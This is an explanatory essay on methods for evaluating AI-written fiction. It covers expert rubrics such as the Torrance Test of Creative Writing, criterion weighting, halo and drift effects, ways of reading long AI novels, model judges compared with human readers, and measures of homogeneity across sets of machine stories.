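*Art or Artifice?* turned its 14 groups of measures into the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. The name and the four headings come from Torrance's tests of creative thinking, in which people come up with ideas, such as unusual uses for an object. In those tests, fluency is the number of ideas, flexibility is their variety, originality is their rarity and elaboration is their detail. The headings fit a finished story rather loosely, and in the writing test fluency includes pacing and endings. Each of the 14 tests is a yes-or-no question, and the expert must give reasons for the answer. A story's score is the number of tests it passes.

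Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited ten new experts: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with MFAs. The experts scored 12 New Yorker stories and 36 machine stories, with an average length of 1,400 words. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had each written a story from a one-sentence summary of each New Yorker plot and then expanded it to about the length of the original. An expert read the four stories that shared a plot, in random order and without authors' names. After answering the 14 questions for each story, the expert ranked the four and guessed who had written them. Three experts scored each group of four, which gave 2,016 answers. The pass rates, in percent, were as follows:

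| Test | New Yorker | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluency** | | | | | |
| Time speeds up and slows down well | 94 | 61 | 53 | 8 | 0.39 |
| Scene and summary are in balance | 92 | 58 | 50 | 8 | 0.27 |
| Idiom, metaphor or allusion is sophisticated | 89 | 14 | 36 | 6 | 0.37 |
| The ending feels earned | 92 | 33 | 19 | 8 | 0.48 |
| The parts form a coherent whole | 92 | 56 | 33 | 22 | 0.27 |
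| **Flexibility** | | | | | |
| Different perspectives are convincing | 72 | 19 | 17 | 8 | 0.44 |
| Inner life and outward action are in balance | 92 | 36 | 19 | 17 | 0.32 |
| Turns are surprising and appropriate | 89 | 31 | 19 | 11 | 0.39 |
| **Originality** | | | | | |
| A reader would take away an original idea | 75 | 11 | 19 | 0 | 0.66 |
| There are no clichés | 92 | 19 | 44 | 3 | 0.40 |
| The form is original | 64 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0.41 |
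| **Elaboration** | | | | | |
| The world is believable to the senses | 94 | 58 | 42 | 17 | 0.33 |
| Characters are as complex as they need to be | 61 | 17 | 17 | 8 | 0.31 |
| There is meaning beneath the surface | 89 | 6 | 11 | 3 | 0.66 |
| **Average** | 85 | 30 | 28 | 9 | 0.41 |

New Yorker stories passed about 12 tests on average, and Claude stories passed about four. The experts ranked the New Yorker story first 89% of the time. The paper appeared at a conference in 2024 and its models are even older, so the pass rates are out of date.

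The figures on agreement are less dated. Experts agreed only moderately on individual tests, but their total scores correlated at 0.69, which implies a reliability of about 0.87 for the average of three experts. Both numbers would be lower if the stories were closer in quality. Experts agreed most on the tests for original ideas and for meaning beneath the surface, which the machine stories nearly always failed and most published stories passed.

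The blinding was also imperfect. Experts scored an average of 3.6 groups each, and some came to recognize patterns in the AI stories, such as the frequent use of "inky darkness". The experts attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI. They recorded these guesses after scoring, but they may well have suspected AI authorship earlier.

Marco and colleagues warn that using such literary human stories may overstate the gap. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, set an easier standard by comparing 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a collection from an online forum, with 100 stories by five recent models. Human raters found a significant difference on only two of 11 criteria, authenticity and elaboration, and the models scored higher on both. Because the raters and criteria were also different, the models'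 stronger results can't be attributed to better models alone.

*CreativityPrism* (2025), a collection of creativity tests for language models, adapts the test by keeping only questions on which the experts reached a kappa of at least 0.4 and an AI judge passed a check against human raters. At most six of the 14 questions can qualify, and those on coherence, pacing and character do not. This makes the scores more reliable, but they cover less of what makes a story good.

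In *Art or Artifice?*, AI judges' answers barely correlated with the experts'. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, got better results by having the AI judge compare each machine story with the New Yorker original on every test. Their best judge ranked 75% of pairs in the same order as the experts, compared with 64% when it read each story alone. They chose the pass mark using the same stories, which inflates the result somewhat.

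*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) reports high agreement between two raters who used the four Torrance headings. In the later Persian study by Modarres and colleagues, five raters used three of the same headings and agreed much less. A rubric's reliability therefore depends on who uses it and which texts they score.

### Creativity is not the same as enjoyment

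A story can score well for creativity and still give little pleasure. In *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, a Kyoto University study from March 2026, Sathya, Huang and Cheng had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 12 stories of about 400 words each. Each of 115 general readers read one story and immediately rated its creativity and how much they enjoyed it. They then scored 11 features, such as surprise, empathy and logical flow, and rated creativity again.

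The first creativity rating correlated with enjoyment at 0.76, so readers who rated their story as more creative usually enjoyed it more. However, 16 readers found their story creative but not enjoyable, while only four found it enjoyable but not creative.

Ratings of creativity and enjoyment had a correlation of 0.76, so the paper goes too far in calling them orthogonal, or unrelated. It bases that claim on finding that different features predicted each rating, but weights for 11 overlapping features are unstable with only 115 readers. The paper's simpler analysis, with the features in four groups, is more convincing. Novelty predicted creativity (with a weight of 0.31) but not enjoyment (−0.03), while emotional resonance predicted both (0.42 and 0.51). An evaluator who wants to know whether readers enjoy a story should ask them directly.

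After scoring the features, 41 readers raised their creativity rating and 18 lowered it. No comparison group rated the story twice without scoring its features, so the scoring may not have caused all of these changes. The result is still a good reason to collect the overall score before the feature scores.

### Weighting the criteria

Two evaluators can have identical scores and pick different winners. Suppose that experts give two stories these marks:

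| | Coherence | Prose | Originality | Average, equal weights | Average, originality counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.25 |
| Story B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Story A wins on equal weights and Story B wins if originality counts double. If originality has weight $w$ and the other two criteria have weight 1, B wins when

$$12 + 8w > 17 + 4w$$

which means when $w$ is above 1.25. More readers can't settle the matter, because the readers may already agree on every mark. The evaluator has to decide how much originality matters, and should do so before seeing the scores. Publishing the separate marks lets other people apply their own weights.

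Counting every question equally is also a choice about weights. The Torrance test does this, but five of its 14 questions are about fluency, so fluency makes up 36% of the total and each of the other headings makes up 21%.

The spread of marks on each criterion also affects the result. If all the stories score 7 or 8 for coherence but anywhere from 2 to 9 for originality, originality determines nearly every ranking, whatever the official weights. Analysts can correct this by subtracting each criterion's average from its marks and dividing by its standard deviation. However, when the stories hardly differ on a criterion, this correction magnifies differences that may be noise.

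### How rubric scores go wrong

The halo effect occurs when a reader's overall impression affects the marks they give for separate criteria. Bouwer and colleagues cite research in which raters thought aloud while using a rubric. The raters relied on their overall impression, especially when marking ideas and structure. An evaluator may then mistake one opinion, recorded under three criteria, for three independent judgments that agree.

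Halo makes marks on different criteria correlate strongly, but so does real skill, because a good writer may be good at everything. Comparing readers helps tell the two apart. Suppose a reader's marks for coherence correlate at 0.8 with their own marks for originality, but at only 0.4 with another reader's. Skill would raise both correlations, so the difference suggests halo. In the Persian study, average ratings of creativity correlated at 0.58 with originality and at 0.25 with elaboration, so the raters weren't simply recording one impression under every criterion.

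Readers can reduce the halo effect by marking every story on one criterion before they start on the next. *Art or Artifice?* recommends that one expert answer all 14 questions about a story, because experts agreed more on the totals than on individual questions. Some of that agreement may come from the halo effect, if experts who liked a story tended to answer yes throughout. The team did not measure how far the questions overlap.

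A rubric can leave out a quality that matters. Surge AI, a company that runs evaluations with professional writers, gives the example of an eight-line poem about the moon that meets every requirement but may still be lifeless. Less obviously, a story told from a single point of view can fail the Torrance question about perspectives however good it is. A gap between the rubric total and a separate overall score is a sign of a missing criterion. The evaluator should read the stories with the largest gaps, along with the experts' reasons, to look for what the rubric omits.

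The AI judge in the study by Tutone and colleagues gave every machine story five out of five on six criteria, including creativity, so those marks can't show which of the stories is best.

**Drift.** Readers can become stricter or more lenient as they work, or start to understand a criterion differently from one another. To detect this, the evaluator slips the same few texts into the beginning, middle and end of the job. If a story's average falls from 7 to 6, readers have become stricter, and if they agree less on these texts, their standards have diverged. Presenting the texts in random order keeps drift from favoring one writer. In the Dutch experiment with other topics and genres, readers always marked the least familiar letters last, so fatigue may explain some of the lower agreement on the new genre.

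A writer who knows a rubric's criteria can add features that appear to meet them without improving the writing. Surge AI describes an automatic leaderboard on which an AI judge strongly preferred a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences to another story. The judge rated it higher on originality, coherence and avoiding clichés. Several professional writers all preferred the other story, and one called the metaphors excessive "to the point of parody". Surge AI runs a competing leaderboard, so it had an incentive to choose a striking example.

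Experts are harder to fool in this way because they can judge whether a metaphor works. In the Torrance experiment, they passed only 14% of Claude's stories for figurative language and often complained that its attempts were overwrought. To check for the problem, evaluators can ask readers who have never seen the rubric to choose between earlier and later drafts. If the later drafts score higher on the rubric but these readers don't prefer them, the writer is meeting the rubric's criteria without improving the writing. The risk is greater when developers use rubric scores to train a model.

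### Choosing between a rubric and an overall judgment

A rubric is useful because other people can inspect the reasons for a score. One Torrance expert wrote that machine stories kept getting "bigger & bigger in scope" at the end and left the characters behind. A second expert can reread the endings and disagree, and a writer can revise them. A writer who learns only that a story ranked fourth out of four doesn't know what to change.

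Overall judgment lets experts recognize a success that nobody wrote into the criteria. A loose plot may suit one story and ruin another, but a fixed list scores both the same way. Separate criteria may also add little if the goal is only a ranking. In the Dutch experiment, checklist totals and overall marks correlated at 0.97 for one set of letters and 0.86 for the other, after correction for random error. The two methods may diverge more for fiction, however, because letters to a company have a plain purpose.

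Overall scores or comparative judgments are usually enough to award a prize or rank models, but evaluators need criteria and written reasons to guide revision. An expert who has read the story can give it an overall score first, then score it on each criterion and write down the reasons for each score. If two stories rank differently by overall score than by rubric score, it makes sense to use the overall score and treat the disagreement as evidence that the rubric needs work.

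## Judging long works

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested short excerpts instead of long works partly because the models of the time could not balance plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without help. They also argue that people write novels piece by piece, so the quality of each excerpt contributes meaningfully to the quality of the whole. That is fair, but readers of the finished book also care whether the pieces fit together.

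### What appears only over length

Plot consistency is the clearest example. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a paper on a memory system for AI fiction writers, describes a case in which Leo leaves a key in a desk drawer and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. If Leo later walks straight to the book, the plot has a hole, however good the two scenes are, and someone who reads only one of them can't notice the inconsistency.

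A character's change of heart is convincing only in light of what the character was like before. A slow chapter may be a welcome rest after a battle or the fourth slow chapter in a row. Whether an ending feels earned can depend on events hundreds of pages earlier.

Repetition also builds up with length. In *Towards A "Novel" Benchmark*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had eight trained readers score 500 works of fiction, averaging about 6,300 words in the English half and 10,700 characters in the Chinese half. In English, GPT-4o's stories scored 4.39 out of 5 for fluency, slightly above the 4.20 for ordinary human stories from the web. They scored only 2.78 for variety of language, against 4.18 for the human stories. The paper describes repetitive narration as a conspicuous flaw in the machine stories.

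The readers also highlighted well and poorly written passages. In the machine stories, the good passages were mostly in the first 40% to 60% of the text. The same readers found good passages throughout the human stories, so reader fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An evaluator who reads only the openings would overrate these models.

Some structural faults already appear in short stories. According to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind examined more than 50,000 AI-generated short stories and found that they over-explained their themes and tended to have tidy, single-track plots. Complete short stories are therefore a useful step between excerpts and novels, and they take much less work to judge than novels.

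### Four ways to read a long work

An evaluator can have people read the whole work and judge it at the end, read a sample of its chapters, score each chapter as they finish it, or annotate passages while they read.

| Design | What it detects well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole work, judged at the end | Whether the ending works, whether the book holds together, boredom that builds up | Where the trouble began, small contradictions that the reader has forgotten |
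| Sampled chapters | Quality of prose and dialogue, a decline if the sample includes late chapters | Contradictions and repetition between chapters, the payoff of earlier events |
| A score after every chapter | Where quality rises or falls | The later value of early material |
| Annotated passages | Particular faults, with evidence that others can check | Things that are absent, such as the end of an abandoned subplot |

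**Sampling chapters.** Sampling saves the most reading, but it is a very poor way to find contradictions. If an evaluator picks $k$ of $n$ chapters at random, the chance that the sample includes both of two particular chapters is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If two chapters contradict each other, a reader given three of the 14 chapters at random has a 3.3% chance of seeing both. With seven chapters, the chance is still only 23%. Sampling is better at detecting a decline in quality, provided that the evaluator takes chapters from the beginning, middle and end of every work. The evaluator should fix these positions in advance and not let the writer or developer choose the chapters.

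Readers who sample a late chapter need a summary of the earlier ones. But a clear summary can make a muddled plot look tidy, so their judgments should not count as evidence about the plot.

Scoring a book after every chapter shows the writer where it needs revision. But a reader who gives chapter three a low score for a dinner scene that seems pointless may learn in chapter twelve that the scene was essential. Readers should also judge the whole book after the last chapter, and this score need not match the average of their chapter scores. Stopping to score may change how people experience the story, so it makes sense to have other readers go through the book without interruption and compare the two groups' verdicts.

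**Annotating passages.** Annotations provide evidence for a verdict, but they draw readers' attention to individual sentences. The annotation form should let readers link passages, because a contradiction involves at least two places in the text. It should also have a field for faults that have no location, such as a mystery that the author never solves.

### AutoFiction

AutoFiction is an attempt to collect several of these kinds of evidence for complete AI novels. Chau Minh Pham, Yapei Chang and Mohit Iyyer created the platform, according to the code documentation for the University of Maryland's *Autofiction* (2026). AI agents write an outline, draft the chapters in parallel, review each chapter and the full book, look for problems between chapters, and revise. Most of the novels come from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People wrote premises and adjusted the prompts,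 but nobody edited the novels' text.

*AutoFiction*, an abstract for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes 41 books in a range of genres. Readers can review a book, comment on a chapter or annotate a paragraph, and the site also records engagement, such as reading time. In early feedback, readers found the novels' descriptions and concepts interesting, but they found faults in coherence over long stretches and in the prose, including repeated ideas, distracting details and weak dialogue.

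These findings are only a rough guide. The abstract doesn't include the number of readers or any scores, and the team says its full paper is not yet finished. The site also labels every book as AI-generated, which tends to lower ratings, and the abstract mentions no human-written novels judged by the same readers. The faults are still plausible, because the developers had already built checks for repeated scenes, inconsistent facts and flat dialogue into the revision process. The readers' complaints suggest that these checks missed some problems, although some of the books come from earlier versions that lacked some of the checks.

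### Other human evaluations of long stories

Few teams have had people read complete machine-written stories of more than 10,000 words. *StoryBox* (Chen, Pan and Li, 2025) describes a system that simulates characters in a shared world and turns the resulting events into stories of that length. People with backgrounds in literature and storytelling compared the stories in pairs on plot, creativity, character, language, conflict and overall quality. The team randomized the order of the stories and limited the number of pairs per session to reduce fatigue.

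The evaluation compared each pair of systems once in each of 20 story settings. With 20 comparisons per pair, the 95% margin of error around an even split is about 22 percentage points, so only a large difference between two systems would be clear.

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* reports a test of much longer works. GPT-5 wrote stories of 14 chapters and at least 40,000 words from five opening situations, with help from different memory systems. Four native English speakers with backgrounds in narrative analysis evaluated 15 of the stories. Two of them read each story, so each reader covered an average of at least 300,000 words.

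| Evaluation | Texts | Length | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 500 stories by people and models | 3,000–12,000 English words or 6,000–20,000 Chinese characters | 8, with two per story |
| Chen and colleagues | Machine stories from 20 settings | More than 10,000 words | One comparison per pair of systems and setting |
| *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, consistency | 36 machine stories | About 8,800 words | 4, with two per story |
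| *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, quality | 15 machine stories | At least 40,000 words | 4, with two per story |
| *AutoFiction* | 41 machine-written books | Book length | Number not published |

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the English stories by prizewinning authors averaged 4.60 overall, compared with 4.08 for other human authors and 2.91 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average rose to 3.65 when it wrote from outlines of human stories. This suggests that much of its weakness lay in planning, though the outlines all came from realist fiction, while most of its other stories were fantasy, romance and similar genres.

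The readers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.74. This is partly because the stories ranged from prizewinners to very poor machine output, and because readers had to reach an alpha above 0.8 with the researchers on ten practice stories before they could start. The agreement may therefore partly reflect the researchers' taste.

The consistency test in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* shows that two careful readers can easily differ about plot errors. Each reader checked 36 stories for 19 types of error, making 684 yes-or-no decisions. Both found an error in seven cases, only one did in 11, and neither did in 666. They agreed 98.4% of the time, but nearly always because neither reader found an error. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.55. After a coordinator settled the disagreements, the final list had just five errors, fewer than the seven both readers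 had found. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The test also counts each type of error once per story, so a novel with one forgotten detail gets the same count as a novel with thirty. To measure how badly errors damage a story, evaluators should record each error and ask readers how much it bothered them.

### The Longform Writing Bench and its average

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to score all its long stories on 16 criteria from S. J. Paech's Longform Writing Bench (2025). Nine are merits, such as nuanced characters, pacing and coherence, and seven are faults, such as weak dialogue and purple prose. The judge scores each from 0 to 20. The paper then multiplies merit scores by five and converts a fault score of $s$ to $5(20-s)$, so 100 is always the best result.

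The judge scores each of the 14 chapters and then the whole piece. If $C_j$ is the average over the 16 criteria for chapter $j$ and $F$ is the average for the whole piece, the story's score is

$$\frac{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_{14} + F}{15}$$

Suppose that a novel has ten chapters at 80 and four at 40, and that the whole piece gets 50. Its score is

$$\frac{10 \times 80 + 4 \times 40 + 50}{15} \approx 67$$

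A mediocre novel that scores 67 on every chapter and as a whole gets the same score. The score would also be the same whether the four bad chapters came at the end, where they might ruin the book, or were scattered through the middle.

The whole-piece score counts for one fifteenth of the total, so a 30-point difference in it changes the total by two points. If it counted for half, the uneven novel would score 59 and the steady one 67. The right weight is a matter of judgment, but evaluators can avoid much of the problem by publishing the whole-piece score separately, along with the chapter scores in order.

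The whole-piece score in this paper has another weakness, because the judge reads the opening situation and a summary instead of the 40,000-word story. A summary can show that the ending is rushed, but it contains little of the story's dialogue or prose, which the judge also scores.

The weights of the criteria also favor features that are visible on a single page. Six of the 16 criteria concern style and creativity, while only two concern the story's world and coherence. In the human evaluation, readers scored five broad qualities, which the team weighted in the same proportions. With these weights, a memory system called StructMem narrowly beat a version in which GPT-5 received the entire story so far, by 80.5 to 80.1. With equal weights, the version with the entire story would have won by 84.2 to 83.0. That version scored higher for coherence and lower for style.

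### Checking that people read the work

De Langis and colleagues observed skimming even with short chatbot replies, and the risk is greater with novels. To guard against it, Wang and colleagues required readers to mark passages and then answer a question about a detail of the story before giving any scores.

One question is a weak check for a novel, since a reader can search the text for the answer or happen to remember that scene. A better check spreads questions over the book and asks about links between distant events, such as why a character recognizes a ring. People who have seen only a summary should try the questions first, and the evaluator should drop any they can answer.

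The pass mark should apply to each part of the book separately. Suppose a quiz has eight questions with four options each, four on each half of the book, and people answer 90% of questions correctly on the parts they have read. If six correct answers are enough to pass, about 19% of people who stopped halfway will pass by guessing. If they need three out of four in each half, only about 5% will. About 10% of people who read the whole book will also fail under the stricter rule, so the evaluator should check the annotations and reading times of anyone who fails before excluding them.

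### What to do when readers stop

Some people will abandon a long work, and leaving them out can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose ten people start each of two novels. Nine finish novel A and rate it 7 on average, while four finish novel B and rate it 8. Novel B wins if only the finishers count.

The evaluator can calculate how much the missing ratings matter. If everyone who stopped would have given a rating of $q$, novel B's average is higher only when

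$$\frac{4 \times 8 + 6q}{10} > \frac{9 \times 7 + q}{10}$$

which means when $q$ is above 6.2. It is unlikely that six people who abandoned a book thought that well of it, unless they stopped for other reasons.

Evaluators should ask readers who don't finish a work where and why they stopped, and have them rate the part they read. The reason matters because a reader who stopped at chapter five out of boredom has given useful evidence about the novel, unlike one who fell ill. The report should include how many readers started, how many finished, and the ratings from both those who finished and those who stopped. Readers also need to know that they will still be paid for the work they did if they stop, or they will have a reason to pretend they finished.

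### Model judges and human readers

A model can process a novel in minutes, but its scores have so far been a weak substitute for readers' opinions. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) compared model scores with average ratings on the review site Goodreads. They collected 600 novels averaging 121,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used 150 of them for the test. They chose books published too recently to be in the models' training data, so that a model could not simply repeat a book's reputation.

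The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that the judge and the readers put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

| How the judge worked | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole book at once | 0.055 | 53% |
| GPT-4o, score updated after each chapter | 0.109 | 55% |
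| GPT-4o, summary and excerpts | 0.134 | 57% |
| GPT-4o, chapters scored separately and averaged | 0.152 | 58% |
| NovelCritique, summary and excerpts | 0.277 | 64% |

Yang and Jin trained NovelCritique, a small model, on reviews of the other 450 books. The whole-book test used only books that fit into the model's input, so its results are not strictly comparable with those of the other methods. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may handle a whole book better.

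Goodreads ratings are an imperfect standard too. They come from people who chose the book, so a romance and a thriller with the same average may have pleased very different audiences. Yang and Jin found that people with moderate opinions are less likely to write a review. They removed some reviews from the training data so that the rest matched each book's spread of ratings, but this can't recover the views of people who gave up on the book and never rated it.

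Model judges agreed more closely with readers who followed a rubric. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the readers on overall quality, with an average correlation of about 0.47. Models did worse on plot, character and setting, with correlations of at most 0.34. For English stories, the four best models' correlations rose to between 0.41 and 0.47 when they scored these qualities directly instead of listing faults and merits first. GPT-4o rated its own stories more generously than the readers did.

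For the 15 long stories in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, the rank correlation between the judge and the readers was 0.55. With so few stories, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.83. The judge's scores were 5.7 points higher than the readers' on average. The judge and readers agreed more on coherence (0.61) than on style and creativity (0.38), although the judge read each chapter in full but saw the complete plot only in summary. The readers also disagreed most with each other about style and creativity.

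Models may be more useful for finding possible errors than for giving a final score. In the paper's consistency test, the judge found four of the five confirmed errors and raised four false alarms. A person can check eight flagged passages much faster than they can reread 36 stories, though some readers still need to read the full text to find what the model missed. Text search can also help. AutoFiction's agents use it to count recurring phrases across a manuscript, and an evaluator can do the same before asking readers whether the repetition bothered them.

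## Judging several works from the same source together

Repetition can spoil a group of separate works just as it can spoil a novel. Suppose a publisher orders ten stories from one writer and likes each one, but four end with a letter from a dead parent. One such ending may move a reader, but someone who reads all ten stories as a book will probably find the third letter tiresome. Judges can detect this problem only by comparing the stories as a set.

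### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose that the letter appears in 30% of one source's stories and 2% of another's, and that its use in one story doesn't affect the next. If a device appears in a share $p$ of a source's stories, the chance that it occurs at least twice in $n$ stories is

$$1 - (1-p)^n - np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

| Stories in the set | Device in 30% of stories | Device in 2% of stories |
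|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 47% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 85% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 99% | 6.0% |

Two stories from the first source reveal the habit less than one time in ten, while ten stories usually do.

Five stories can be enough to show that a source relies on stock devices, because a source with one such device often has others. If it has four unrelated devices, each in 30% of its stories, the chance that at least one of them repeats in a set of five is 92%. If each device is in 2% of its stories, the chance is 1.5%.

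Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured real rates for character names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. On average, a model gave its favorite name, such as Elara or Elias, to more than 20% of its named characters. The team summarized the repetition as the chance that two characters drawn at random share a name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this chance is

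$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If ten heroes include three Elaras, two Eliases and five with unique names, the chance that two heroes picked at random share a name is $(6+2)/90$, or 8.9%. The average across models was 7.3%. The team's best method, in which the model proposes several sets of names and a program rejects the overused ones, reduced it to 0.4%.

Three readers, one of them the paper's first author, then compared pairs of stories with and without this method. They didn't know which was which, and they showed no significant preference. With only 12 pairs, the test could easily have missed a modest preference. But there is little reason to expect a large one, because the name Elara is fine the first time a reader sees it.

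### Running a set comparison

The evaluator first decides whether the stories in a set should all answer the same prompt or each answer a different one. Sets from one prompt show whether a source has more than one idea for a task, which matters for a tool that offers a writer several alternatives. For a collection, the evaluator needs sets from different prompts to see whether the source repeats its habits across subjects. A source might write the same story each time it gets a particular prompt, yet write a different story when the prompt changes. Most of the studies below use sets from one prompt, so they are better evidence about alternatives than about collections.

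The evaluator should choose the prompts before seeing any output and give the same ones to both sources. The stories should go into the sets without selection, including the failures, because a set of the best five out of fifty partly reflects the taste of whoever picked them. If an editor will select stories in practice, the evaluator can include that step but should apply it to both sources.

The evaluator should also decide whether to give a model its earlier stories when it writes a new one. A person who writes ten stories remembers the first nine, but a model that writes each one in a new conversation has no access to the others. Either arrangement can be fair, depending on how people will use the model.

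**Set size.** *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models and found that they often look at five to ten outputs to gauge a model's range. Five to ten is a sensible set size for human readers too. The sets being compared must be the same size, since a larger set has more chances to repeat something. As with single texts, covering many prompts with small sets is better than covering one prompt with a large set.

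Software can handle larger samples than readers can. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) tested three models and found that the average similarity between texts hardly changed once the sample reached 40 to 50 texts per prompt.

**Grouping or mixing the texts.** Readers need to see a source's stories together to judge how varied they are. But after three stories with the same twist, they may mark down the fourth for a fault that a new reader wouldn't notice. To measure the quality of single stories, the evaluator should give other readers one story from each source, in random order. Another way to judge variety is to mix stories from several sources and ask readers which ones resemble each other, without telling them which stories belong together. The evaluator then counts how often the similar stories came from the same source.

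Readers should rate quality and variety separately, and also say which set they would rather read. People disagree about what counts as variety, so the evaluator needs to define it. One researcher described stories that had many different plots but were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether they were similar. The evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by asking separately about plots, characters, style and endings.

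Judging variety is hard even with short texts. Reif and colleagues asked 47 people which of two sets of short descriptions of fantasy monsters or places was more varied. The two sets in each pair came from the same prompt but from slightly different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Participants were 12 percentage points more accurate when they saw the descriptions in a graph that merged shared wording than in a plain list. The researchers always counted the higher-temperature set as the more varied one, but temperature is only a rough guide to the variety readers care about.

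The list worked better in two other experiments, which asked about details such as which name appeared most often. Participants were about 6 points more accurate with it when judging one set and 10 points more accurate when comparing two. They still complained that a list made them "scroll a lot and remember what you read 20 lines ago". Whole stories strain memory much more, so it would help to have readers write a line about the plot, main character and ending after each story, and look back at these notes when they rate the set.

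### An experiment with sets of five stories

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, had people rate the quality and diversity of stories separately. They compared their own training method, DivLM, with two from earlier papers, DQO and DDPO. All three are meant to make a model's output more varied, and all were applied to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Each version of the model wrote five stories for each of 30 prompts. Three people read each set of five and gave it one score for quality and one for diversity, both from 1 to 5.

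The last column of the table comes from a larger test with 100 prompts and ten stories per prompt. It shows the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the embeddings of two stories from the same prompt. Embeddings are lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
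| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.236 |
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.226 |

DQO and DivLM would have looked equally good if only quality had been scored, but their diversity scores differ by more than a point. If scores for sets vary with a standard deviation of about one point, the 95% margin for a difference between two methods is roughly half a point. DivLM's advantage would then be clear, but the small gap between DQO and DDPO could easily be due to chance.

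DDPO's stories were the furthest apart by embedding distance, but readers found them hardly more varied than DQO's. They were also bad stories, and in the larger test only 1.7% of them passed an automatic check for a complete narrative. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that readers are reluctant to call a set of poor stories diverse, even if the stories differ from one another.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one bad method. Unfinished stories also give readers less plot to compare, so the sets may really have had less of the variety that readers notice. The same people scored quality and variety, so the halo effect could also have made good stories seem more varied than they were. Evaluators could test this by having different people rate quality and variety, or by comparing sets of equal quality.

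The paper gives no figure for how much the three evaluators agreed on the sets, and the evaluators did not rate any sets of human stories. On the computed measure, human stories written for the same prompts had an average distance of 0.297, higher than any model's.

### Do models keep telling the same story?

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked readers to compare stories rather than score their diversity. A reader saw a reference story and two others, all from the same prompt, and chose which of the two had a plot closer to the reference. The human stories came from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, were 200 to 300 words long and had at least 100 upvotes. For each of 44 prompts, the team took two stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, to reduce the risk that one writer had copied ideas from the other.

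Two people judged each of 100 such triplets and agreed on 86% of them. When a model had written the reference, readers found another model's story closer to it than a person's in 91% of judgments. In 11 triplets, people had written both the reference and one of the other stories, but readers still judged the model's story closer to the reference in eight of them.

To compare ten models, the team used software that extracted the themes, actions and outcomes from each story and compared their embeddings. Its choices matched the readers' 82% of the time. When one of the two stories came from the same source as the reference, the software picked it 80% to 90% of the time for most models. The figure was 74% for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and 31% for people.

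If all the sources wrote interchangeable stories, the figure would be 50%. The human figure can be lower if models write something like an average story. If the human stories were points spread around a circle and the machine stories were points at its center, two random human stories would be closer to each other than to the machine stories only a third of the time. The human figure would then be 33%, close to what the team found.

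The human figure also depends on which models are in the comparison. When only an AI judge's most confident verdicts were counted, it was 7% against four leading models, 22% against mid-sized open models, and 50% against three versions of a small model whose plots were unlike people's. It is therefore not a general measure of how varied human stories are.

Simple remedies did little to make the machine stories more varied. The team gave each model all the earlier machine stories for the prompt and asked for a story as different from them as possible. The new stories were somewhat more varied, but machine stories remained much closer to each other than to human ones. Raising the temperature had little effect on models that had been through preference training.

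Stories can also repeat each other in one respect and differ in another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared chatbot replies on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. They first had people rate 90 pairs of replies for similarity of meaning and of form, with three ratings per pair. A measure that matched the replies sentence by sentence correlated with the ratings of meaning at 0.61. Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings of meaning at 0.42 and with the ratings of form at only 0.14, so a reader may find two texts quite different even when their embeddings are close.

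The team then tested 15 open models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. Replies by the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while replies by different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. On these measures, a set of replies from a newer model tends to be less varied than a set from an older one, and mixing models adds more variety than it used to.

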